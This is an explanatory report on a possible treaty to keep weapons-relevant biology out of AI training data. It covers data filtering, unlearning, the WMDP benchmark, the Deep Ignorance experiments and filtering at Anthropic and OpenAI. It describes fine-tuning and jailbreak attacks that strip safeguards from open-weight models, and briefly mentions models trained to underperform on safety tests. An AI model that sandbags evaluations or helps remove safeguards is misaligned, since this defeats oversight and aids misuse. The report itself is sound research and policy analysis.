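# Keeping dangerous knowledge out of AI training data by treaty: feasibility, verification and indirect learning

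## What a treaty on training data would have to achieve

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their knowledge from the text developers train them on. That text includes a good deal of science, some of which could help a person make a weapon. In a treaty on training data, states would agree not to train AI models on certain dangerous material, such as methods for making pathogens more harmful. No such treaty exists as of October 2026. It would rely on data filtering, an existing technique that removes chosen material from the training data before the model is trained.

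Scientists in both the United States and China have shown interest in filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, lists shared filters for weapons-relevant content among its priorities for biological and chemical security. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, and the steering committee included members from the University of California, Berkeley and Tsinghua University. The writers describe it as a consensus on research, not a policy document, and it does not commit any government to act.

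### How a language model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They delete duplicates and can also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Next comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text or other data from a very large collection. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the model predicts wrongly, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network, which are called weights or parameters. The finished model consists of these weights, so it contains no stored documents that an inspector could search.

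A pretrained model has broad information but is not yet a usable product. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which is a further, much smaller round of training on chosen data. The report gives the example of a general model trained further on radiological images. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the training process rewards the model's good answers and penalises its bad ones. The reward may follow human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether computer code runs correctly. Finally, developers join the model to other software, including filters on its inputs and outputs and, often, a connection to the web.

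Dangerous material can enter at nearly every one of these points. In pretraining, developers include it unintentionally, as a few papers among hundreds of millions of documents. In fine-tuning, someone adds it deliberately, and that person may not be the original developer. Some fine-tuning data is now synthetic (written by a machine), so one model's knowledge can pass to another through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Reinforcement learning may not require any dangerous documents. A model rewarded for solving hard programming problems could become better at attacking software without reading a manual on the subject. A web connection also permits in-context use, in which a model uses information from the prompt or a search tool without any change to its parameters.

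A treaty that covered only pretraining data would address the stage at which models acquire most of their factual knowledge, but it would miss a growing share of what makes them capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation while the model is answering.

### Keeping knowledge out, and training a model to refuse

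Most safeguards in use today leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Developers fine-tune the model to decline harmful requests, and may add filters that block suspicious questions and answers. People have found many ways around these measures by rewording their requests, which is known as jailbreaking. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that attributes this weakness to how fine-tuning works. It typically adds a small "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact, so a little more training can bring them back.

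How much this matters depends on how the developer releases the model. Users of a closed model send questions to the developer's computers and receive answers, but never hold the parameters. The developer can watch for misuse, block an account, repair a weakness or withdraw the model. The parameters of an open-weight model are published, so anyone can run and retrain it. Nobody monitors its use, and nobody can recall the copies. EleutherAI, the research group that led the filtering work, points out in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that users can fine-tune refusal away, sometimes by accident. In the earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues review, attackers consistently needed no more than several hundred steps of further training, each a small update of the parameters, to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

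If exclusion keeps the knowledge out of the model's parameters, removing safeguards cannot bring it back, and an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it. The useful measure is tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to give a model an ability that its developer kept out. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted such training for far longer than models with safeguards added later, though not indefinitely.

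Unlearning, which falls between refusal and exclusion, means training a finished model to lose knowledge it has acquired. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed one such method and brought models' scores on questions about hazardous biology close to guessing. But they conceded that it did not stop people who held a model's weights from retraining the knowledge into it. They had a similar doubt about filtering, since users could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Expert opinion has since shifted somewhat towards filtering. The Singapore document of 2026 describes careful curation of training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". This ranks curation above weak alternatives but does not claim that filtered models are safe.

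The comparison still matters because, by the same document's estimate, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 3 to 12 months. An ability that a closed model has today, behind monitoring and filters, may well be available within a year in an open-weight model without those safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works against precise facts, which a model learns from a small number of documents, but works poorly against general tendencies such as abusive language, which require no exact knowledge. If this conjecture is right, the technical detail of weapons is among the more promising things to leave out of training data.

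### Measuring dangerous knowledge by proxy

A thorough public test of weapon-making knowledge would itself help weapon-makers, so researchers who want to know whether filtering has worked test proxy knowledge, which is less sensitive and stands in for the dangerous kind. The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024. Researchers still use its 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, counts 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question offers four answers, so a model that guesses at random will score about 25 per cent.

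Li and colleagues looked for questions about a precursor to something hazardous, a component of it, or a closely related topic. Published research on enhancing known pathogens, for instance, is a precursor to designing new ones. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and specialists removed any they judged too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions and tested two models on them privately, before and after unlearning. Both times, scores on the private questions were close to scores on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for the sensitive ones, at least for those two models and for textbook knowledge.

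A model that scores low on the benchmark probably lacks the knowledge needed to help make a weapon, but a high score does not show that a model is dangerous. Making a weapon requires someone to combine many facts in the right order, which a multiple-choice test does not measure. A model could also score well without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology part, well above chance, and they had to build stricter versions of the test before they could trust it.

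Much of what the questions cover is dual-use knowledge, useful both for legitimate work and for making weapons or carrying out attacks. Research on viral vectors, one of the benchmark's topics, underlies gene therapy. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method, the models also lost much of their knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Filtering need not do the same damage, but the people who decide what to remove still face the problem that attackers want some of the same knowledge that doctors and network engineers need.

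### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an invention for the purpose of illustration and comes from no draft or official proposal:

> No Party shall train, or permit anyone under its jurisdiction to train, an AI model above the size stated in Annex A on material listed in Annex B.

For such a clause to make the world safer, five things have to be true together:

1. The parties can define the material.
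2. Developers can remove it.
3. Its removal leaves the model unable to help.
4. A rival state can check that the removal took place.
5. The parties want to comply.

The links are in series, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. (The figure of 80 per cent is arbitrary and serves only to show how quickly the odds fall.)

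Defining what the treaty covers would be hard. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not attempt a definition. They used the WMDP biology questions as their target and warned that real boundaries tend to leave grey areas for people to exploit. A precise public list of the most dangerous papers in Annex B would also show people where to find the knowledge, which is the same problem that makes proxies necessary. Annex A could state the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. But a short fine-tuning run on listed papers might then fall below the threshold, even when the model it alters is enormous. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), contrasts AI with missiles, for which states have agreed limits on range and payload. He thinks nobody yet understands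 AI well enough to write thresholds that would last.

Removing dangerous documents is mostly an engineering problem. Filters have to sort hundreds of millions of documents in many languages, and they miss some dangerous documents and remove some harmless ones, but O'Brien and colleagues consider better filters achievable.

The third link raises the question of indirect acquisition, in which a model gains an excluded ability by any route other than training on the excluded material. Distillation and in-context use are two such routes. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, could still answer questions about a dangerous topic when the relevant passage was in the prompt. The most troublesome route for a treaty would be out-of-context reasoning, in which a model combines hints from many documents to infer a fact that no training document states. The knowledge might then appear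 even if every party fully complied with Annex B.

Compliance would be hard to check because a training collection is a set of files, and files are easy to hide. Lewis recalls that the United States mistakenly bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples had seemed to link it to weapons production. Satellite images of a data centre would reveal even less. Testing the finished model would not be enough either, because a developer could train it to underperform on the tests. The Singapore document describes models that understate their abilities under test as a research problem that needs urgent work. Outsiders currently learn little even from developers who volunteer information. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it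 had worked.

The last requirement is that states be willing to comply, though Lewis would put it first. He argues that states can reach agreement only if they see the same threat and agree that it needs a joint answer, and he finds neither China nor Russia ready for serious talks. He also warns that a state may negotiate to slow its rival, and says that in conventional arms talks China used to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own. Negotiating an annex of forbidden texts and model sizes would give states many opportunities to use such tactics.

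### Two aims that need separate treatment

Governments might want this clause to deny help to terrorists and criminals, or to restrain one another's weapons programmes. It could achieve the first aim without achieving the second.

One threat is an individual or small group with bad intentions and little training. EleutherAI does not expect filtering to withstand fine-tuning on unlimited amounts of good data, but hopes it will resist "data-scarce actors", a description that fits most criminals reasonably well. Nathan Paxton, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic documented, for the first time, misuse that could support developing biological weapons. In one case, the company's model supplied information because the research looked legitimate. A national law could also require filtering, but published weights cross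 borders and stay in circulation, so one country's release can undermine the precautions of all the others. This is the best argument for a treaty over separate national rules. Verification is also easier for this threat than for others, because the models criminals can obtain are mainly those open to the public, and a foreign government can download an open-weight model and test it as thoroughly as it likes.

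A government with a weapons programme has its own scientists, laboratories and unpublished results, and could secretly fine-tune a model on them even if the model's original training data contained nothing dangerous. Paxton argues that a state's interest in biological weapons arises from its long-term strategy, well before the technical work, and that the use of a dual-use tool reveals almost nothing about what the user intends. Lewis argues that such weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use, and that AI does not change this. If both are right, lack of knowledge was never the main thing holding governments back, and keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model will not restrain them much. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already restricts the development of the weapons themselves. To reinforce it, a training-data clause would have to cover the secret models inside military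 laboratories, which inspectors would find hardest to examine.

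## The Deep Ignorance experiment: removing biology text from a language model

A treaty on training data could deny AI help to terrorists and criminals only if a model that never trained on the dangerous material is less useful to them. The most thorough public test of this comes from O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI) and the University of Oxford. They released their results in August 2025 and published them in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They trained a family of language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on the same text with most of its dual-use biology removed, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. Few groups outside the large companies can afford such experiments. Training each model took 128 Nvidia H100 chips about five days, and the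 computing contract for the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

### How the filter works

Every model in the main experiment had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English-language web documents. The other 50 billion were used in a final phase called annealing, in which developers raise the share of high-quality and specialist text. About 30 per cent of the annealing text was academic, so models were more likely to pick up technical biology in this phase than in the first.

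O'Brien and colleagues built their filter using two sets of papers that Li and colleagues had assembled, with 24,453 scientific papers on the subjects covered by the WMDP biology questions and 66,360 papers on general biology. To make a blocklist from the first set, they had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read 15,231 of the papers and pick out specialised terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. The model then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They also dropped terms that are common throughout biology, which left 6,178. Any document containing fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data, so a plain text search could clear more than 90 per cent of the collection with very little computation.

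Documents with two or more listed terms could go on to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that the researchers had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents to recognise the target material. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had another model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts and exams to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in those forms. The classifier scored long documents in pieces, and the whole document was removed if any piece had a probability of about 1 per cent or more of containing the target material.

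The researchers compared two main filters. The "strong" filter removed every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42 per cent of documents in pretraining and 9.36 per cent in annealing. The "weak" filter treated the pretraining data the same way, but in annealing it used the classifier to keep some of the documents the blocklist had caught, and removed 4.96 per cent.

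A model trained on less text, or less science, may perform worse for reasons unrelated to the banned subject. The researchers therefore trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text a second time, to bring their total up to 550 billion tokens. For the weak filter's annealing phase, they also replaced removed text with documents that the blocklist had caught and the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific writing about the same.

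Applying both stages to all the data, the most demanding arrangement, added only 0.83 per cent to the computation that training required. By the researchers' breakdown, about 70 per cent of that addition went on preparing labelled examples and training the classifier, which a developer need not repeat for each new model. These figures would be a good answer to a government that objected to a filtering rule because of the computation involved.

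### Errors in the filter

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on about 30,000 labelled documents. It caught 98 per cent of the target documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were targets. They published no equivalent rates for the classifier. They did not measure either stage on the real training collection, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

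Both of the blocklist's figures probably overstate its accuracy. The web pages in the test were ones that the blocklist had already caught, so the test could not reveal relevant pages that it had missed. More than a third of the test documents were relevant, a far higher share than on the open web. Another version of the filter gives a rough estimate of the real share. Its classifier removed only documents that it rated more likely than not to be relevant, which came to 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents, against 8.42 per cent for the blocklist. If the classifier was about right, roughly eight in every nine documents that the blocklist removed were harmless.

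Even the weak filter removed some harmless text. A random sample of what it removed includes a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, an encyclopaedia entry on a college basketball tournament that Covid-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about disguising compiled code. Such mistakes matter little in a research project, but under a treaty they would cause arguments, since each party could accuse the others of filtering too loosely, and companies would complain about losing text that their rivals had kept.

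Documents that the filter misses matter more for safety. If about 1 per cent of 410 million documents are relevant, a filter that misses 2 per cent of them leaves tens of thousands in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that their filters must have caught enough, because the models' scores fell so far. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but an inspector could not judge from the scores how clean the data are. The filter was also trained only on English text, which is a serious gap for an agreement that would have to include China.

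### What the filtered models no longer knew

The researchers scored the models on the WMDP biology questions and on two stricter versions of the test. The first omits 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. The second gives the model the question without the options and checks which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; random guessing would score 25 per cent in each of the first four rows.

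| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, guessable questions removed | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, a broad academic test | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The strongly filtered model did no better than chance when the options were hidden. When they were visible, the filtered models kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. They may still have been using clues in the wording, or ordinary biology may have been enough to rule out some wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues excluded another explanation for the filtered models' lower scores, that the filter had removed so many quiz-like documents that the models could no longer handle the format. They gave an unfiltered and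 a filtered model extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both scores rose by about two points, and the gap between them remained.

The general scores hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering makes models better. The researchers' separate test of benign biology left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the target. The finding that filtering did not damage unrelated abilities is therefore sound, but it doesn't show whether a filtered model would be less useful to a vaccine researcher, whose subject is closely related to what the filter removed.

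The unfiltered model was also not very good. The researchers stopped training it once it passed 50 per cent on the full WMDP biology test, on which Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scores 72 per cent. The filter therefore removed only a modest amount of knowledge, and the experiment does not show whether the same filter would reduce a far more capable model's score to chance.

### The fine-tuning attack

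For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues took the unfiltered model and applied the best safeguards they knew of that a developer can add after pretraining. One was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when the forbidden subject comes up. Another version added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke the unwanted behaviour and then trains against it. On ordinary questions these methods did about as well as filtering, slightly better when the answer options were shown and slightly worse when they were hidden. On this evidence, a developer who planned to keep the model on its own computers would have had little reason to prefer filtering.

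The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned each model, as someone who had downloaded it could. They trained on the papers that Li and colleagues had collected, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This was a severe test because the WMDP questions came from those same papers. In the ten earlier studies they compared, no attack on a model of this kind had lasted more than 3,000 steps.

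The filtered models resisted the attack for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Their scores rose as the attack went on, but after the full 300 million tokens they were still well below the unfiltered model's. The researchers show this recovery as a curve and give no single figure for it, so the safest summary is that the attack restored part of the knowledge and a longer one would probably have restored more.

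Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, which can disable a safeguard by accident. O'Brien and colleagues imitated this by training the models on Wikipedia articles. The contrast between the methods was even clearer than under deliberate attack. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology tests did not change.

An attacker might also use the documents that the filter removed. In the conference version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues tried this with the 80,000 removed annealing documents that the classifier had rated most suspicious. The models learned noticeably less from these than from the same quantity of more closely relevant text from the WMDP papers, though the researchers expect the difference to shrink for an attacker who has everything the filter removed. They have not released the full set of removed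 documents. A treaty body that kept a master copy of excluded material to check compliance would have to guard it well.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that filtering doesn't give much protection in absolute terms. The full attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run ten thousand. They hope that good text to train on will be hard to find. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP questions and papers, with expert help, and that material was deliberately harmless. A library of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But O'Brien's team admits that nobody has measured how the effort that goes into such a library relates to the damage it can do, and the value of filtering against a determined criminal depends on that relationship.

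The protection also seems limited to factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model that another group had trained without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart, and considerably easier to corrupt with a prompt full of bad examples. This fits their conjecture that filtering works better against precise facts than against general tendencies, although both models were small.

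### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

An attacker who has the right document may not need to retrain a filtered model. To test whether the models could use information supplied in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the WMDP collection and had a commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a multiple-choice question about each. It was told to write questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did badly without the abstracts but, like the unfiltered model, did well when the abstracts were in the prompt.

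This test measures reading, and finding an answer in a short passage is much easier than working through a long technical procedure. A model of this size might well fail at the harder task with or without filtering. Even so, the result is a problem for a treaty that covers only training data, because filtering did not reduce the models' ability to read about biology, and much of what they could not recall is in published papers.

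When the researchers added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. The two methods complement each other, since filtering keeps facts out of the parameters and circuit breaking hinders the model from using facts in the prompt. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers first fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, which anyone who has downloaded the parameters can do. This is probably because the fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking and the abstracts then supplied the information that had been filtered out.

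O'Brien and colleagues point out that the same weakness could be useful for closed models. A company could train a model without dual-use biology and connect it to a library of the missing papers only when a trusted user, such as a vaccine laboratory, was asking. Researchers would keep most of the benefit of the excluded knowledge. This would not work for a model that anyone can download, because the company must control the model to restrict access to the library.

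### Filtering single words

Both filters judged whole documents, so they could remove an otherwise harmless article because of one paragraph, or miss a dangerous sentence in a long and innocent page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford University, and Alec Radford, an independent researcher, tried removing individual tokens instead. They lacked the computing power to train models large enough to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to produce models that were ignorant of medicine but still knew biology. Medicine is a rather distant proxy for knowledge of weapons.

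Researchers tested two ways of filtering out medical text token by token. In one, the medical words stay in the text as context, but the training algorithm skips them when it adjusts the parameters. In the other, a blank marker replaces them. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering by token reduced medical knowledge as much as filtering out whole documents did, and it did less harm to knowledge of biology.

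The researchers trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, measured how well each predicted medical text, and calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would have needed to predict it equally well. For the largest model trained with blank markers, an unfiltered model would have needed about one seven-thousandth of the computation they used. For document filtering, it would have needed about one thirtieth. Predictions improve more slowly with computation in filtered models than in unfiltered ones, so the gap widens as the models grow. The largest token-filtered models also scored around chance on questions from two medical licensing and entrance exams, and their written answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often as those of unfiltered models.

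If that trend continued up to the largest commercial models, a ban on training data would be most effective for the models that worry governments most. But that is a long way to extrapolate from 1.8 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford note an opposing effect: models that learn efficiently may need only a few examples that the filter has missed. They found that a stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, given enough training, but would remove more harmless text.

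The figure of 7,000 describes how slowly a model learns medicine from text that has had the medicine removed, not how hard it is to teach the model medicine afterwards. Rathi and Radford report that token filtering was ten times as robust to such teaching as a leading unlearning method, but later work suggests the advantage is smaller.

### Training against the forbidden text

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by training their models on false biology. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite papers the filter had removed so that they contained errors, then mixed these into the training data. They expected this to make the true facts harder to learn. In most of their tests it did not help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology familiarised the models with the vocabulary of the questions.

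Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi, of the Swiss university EPFL, had more success with a simpler idea in *DETER* (2026). They also used medicine as their proxy. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of all tokens, and trained on the rest in the normal way. But after every 50 normal steps, they took one step that adjusted the parameters to make the model worse at predicting a batch of the most medical documents.

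They then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a medical database, and counted how many tokens it took before the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did. The table gives the counts in millions of tokens. For unlearning, they applied Li and colleagues' method to a model already trained on filtered documents.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
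|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone, and its advantage had grown with each increase in size. For the largest models, Glarou and Jaggi weakened the suppression and filtered more tokens, so the method in the last row differs slightly from that in the others. The side effects were small. General predictions were hardly worse than the unfiltered model's, though biology, the subject closest to medicine, was affected somewhat more than under document filtering.

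In the document filtering column, larger models were no harder to retrain than small ones, and if anything slightly easier. The hundred thousand tokens needed for retraining is about as much text as a novel. Token filtering had an enormous effect on learning during pretraining but only doubled the amount of text needed for retraining.

These numbers look far worse than the 300 million tokens that the Deep Ignorance models withstood, partly because the two experiments measured different things. A model can become better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, well before it can answer a medical question. The unfiltered models in *DETER* were also smaller, so the attacker had a lower level of performance to match. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested the models on medical questions, DETER still outperformed document filtering but no longer outperformed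 token filtering. Suppression of this kind delays an attacker, but nobody has yet tried it on a model of commercial size or on knowledge closer to weapons.

A treaty that simply banned all training on listed material would also prohibit DETER, which trains on the forbidden documents in reverse. A sensible clause might allow such use, but it would be harder to verify than a plain ban. An inspector who found the documents in a company's training files would have to establish whether the company had trained on them normally or in reverse.

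### O'Brien's second thoughts

By the autumn of 2026 Kyle O'Brien, who had led the filtering work, thought that his paper had been too optimistic. He now argues that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune them on the missing material or put it in the prompt. Both facts were in the original paper, but he now gives them more weight. He wishes he had presented the study as showing how filtering fails as well as what it can do.

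His main reason is that models have become much more useful to people who already have the information. In the paper, O'Brien and colleagues played down the danger of supplying documents in the prompt, arguing that anyone with a search tool could read them without the model's help. O'Brien now thinks this view reflected the chatbots of summer 2025. He says that although he knows how to program, he gains a great deal from many AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, a person who has found the right papers might still gain a lot from a model that can work through them.

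The analogy is limited because O'Brien is an expert working with software, where an agent can try something and see at once whether it worked. A novice in a laboratory doesn't have that advantage. But his argument shows that any ban on training data assumes knowledge is what's scarce. If models increasingly supply skilled work, keeping facts out of them will hinder an attacker less each year, even if the filters don't get worse.

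He wants developers to look for ways to make an open-weight model unable to learn the dangerous material later or to reason about it when someone supplies it. He believes this requires new science and that scaling up known techniques will not be enough. He still supports filtering, which he expects to work for a time if developers do it aggressively, but he complains that the companies releasing open-weight models have barely begun to invest even in that.

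## Filtering at the leading laboratories: Anthropic and OpenAI

O'Brien and colleagues built their Deep Ignorance models purely for research. Anthropic and OpenAI, which train far larger models for paying customers, have also tried filtering, but their published results are less encouraging. Neither company has released enough detail for outsiders to tell whether filtering itself is weak or the companies applied it too lightly.

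### Anthropic's experiment of August 2025

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, described an attempt at Anthropic to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pretraining data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the other on text that a classifier had cleared. They replaced what the classifier removed with text from a larger pool, so both models saw the same number of documents.

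The researchers tried six methods of classifying documents. The cheapest matched documents against a list of names. The most expensive gave a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a written description of the forbidden content and asked it to judge each document. The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing these methods, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering exam questions in chemistry and biology, and a version of it without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. They calculated an F1 score for each method, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses harmful documents or flags harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 0.96, but running it over the whole training collection would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned for the task, which scored 0.94.

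They also tried the two classifiers in sequence. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done well. A treaty body that certified filters by their scores on a test set could likewise approve filters that fail on real training data.

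With the small classifier alone, the researchers reported a 33 per cent cut in weapons-related accuracy. The raw scores on WMDP questions fell much less, from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing scores 25 per cent, the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8 points above it:

(8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 = 0.33

The filter therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over random guessing. The same 2.9-point drop is about 9 per cent of the raw score. Measuring from chance is fairer, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Chen and colleagues give each score a margin of 0.4 points. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the true cut could be as small as 25 per cent or as large as 41 per cent.

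By the same calculation, the Deep Ignorance filters produced a cut of 42 to 46 per cent on the full set of WMDP biology questions. The two experiments may not have used the same questions, but their results are closer by this measure than their raw scores are.

Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on their tests of harmless abilities, which included ordinary chemistry and biology. But even their unfiltered model contained little knowledge about weapons, so filtering could remove little. They describe the model's size only as "medium" and don't say what share of the text they removed. They also left open how much of the missing knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning the model or supplying documents in the prompt. The experiment shows that a company can filter its own training data without obvious damage to the model, but it is poor evidence of how filtering would affect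 a model capable enough to be dangerous.

### The Claude Opus 4 system card

Anthropic had released a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4, three months earlier. Its *System Card* (2025) for that model and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 states that the company used "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, but does not state what the classifiers looked for. Its account of the CBRN tests does not mention removing weapons text or compare either model with an unfiltered version. Some people have claimed online that Anthropic filtered Opus 4's training data to keep the model below a danger threshold and did not clearly succeed, but the company's account of the training data and weapons tests does not confirm this.

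Anthropic has published its threshold for stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. It requires them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain CBRN weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached this threshold, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25 per cent on average, while those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent. Every plan contained errors that would have made it fail.

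Opus 4 did less well on 33 questions about biological weapons, giving better answers than human experts on 17 of them. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did so on 18. This lack of progress is weak evidence of a filter, because the scores differ by only one question and Anthropic considers the human grading of this test unreliable.

Anthropic gave the model search and research tools when it tested the model's knowledge, because a real user would have them. Filtering the training data would therefore bring a model below the threshold only if it made the model less helpful even when it could look things up.

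### Jerry Wei's case against relying on filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, has since explained on X why the company decided that filtering was not the right approach for chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged filtering's main advantage, which is that jailbreaks and stolen parameters matter much less when the model lacks the knowledge.

Wei's first objection was that removing only very specific material, such as text directly about chemical and biological weapons, had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results. He thought more research might improve them, but that success would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists. He was not convinced the reduction in risk would be worth that loss. He also expected filtering to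 become less effective as models increasingly used tools to do their own research. Anthropic had also tried filtering that kind of material, but the result did not give it enough assurance.

Anthropic relies instead on separate classifiers that screen questions and answers while people use the model. Wei prefers these because the company can adapt them to new threats and update them when someone finds a way around them. He accepts that filtering may still be useful in fields where little of the knowledge has legitimate uses.

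Wei gave no figures for the "relatively small effects" he described. He could easily have meant the 2.9-point fall that Chen and colleagues presented as a one-third reduction, or he could have meant later, larger experiments that Anthropic has not published.

O'Brien, replying in a personal capacity, welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their mind about filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a filter with several stages, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked how much neighbouring knowledge the models lost for each reduction in danger, and whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks designed by experts. Finally, he asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own project, extra general biology prevented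 most of the damage to legitimate knowledge, so an experiment that skipped this step could make broad filtering look more damaging than it needs to be.

O'Brien also questioned whether one model has to serve everybody, since few people need advanced knowledge of pathogens and the danger comes mostly from the general public. He suggested that a company pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two from it. More than 99 per cent of users would get a general model, whose biology might reach the level of a first-year doctoral student. The company would train a copy further on the removed material and offer it only to registered users, such as biologists.

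This is a good answer to Wei's worry about science, but not to his worry about tools. Even if the filtering were perfect, a model with a search engine could find the papers. To prevent that, the company would have to monitor the model or train it to decline, and if those safeguards worked well enough, the company would hardly need the filter.

That argument is fairly convincing for a model that stays on the company's computers. It fails for open-weight models because their users can remove such safeguards. Anthropic's decision about its own products therefore doesn't show that governments should reject filtering.

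### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company filtered their pretraining data with CBRN filters it had already built for GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. OpenAI also cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

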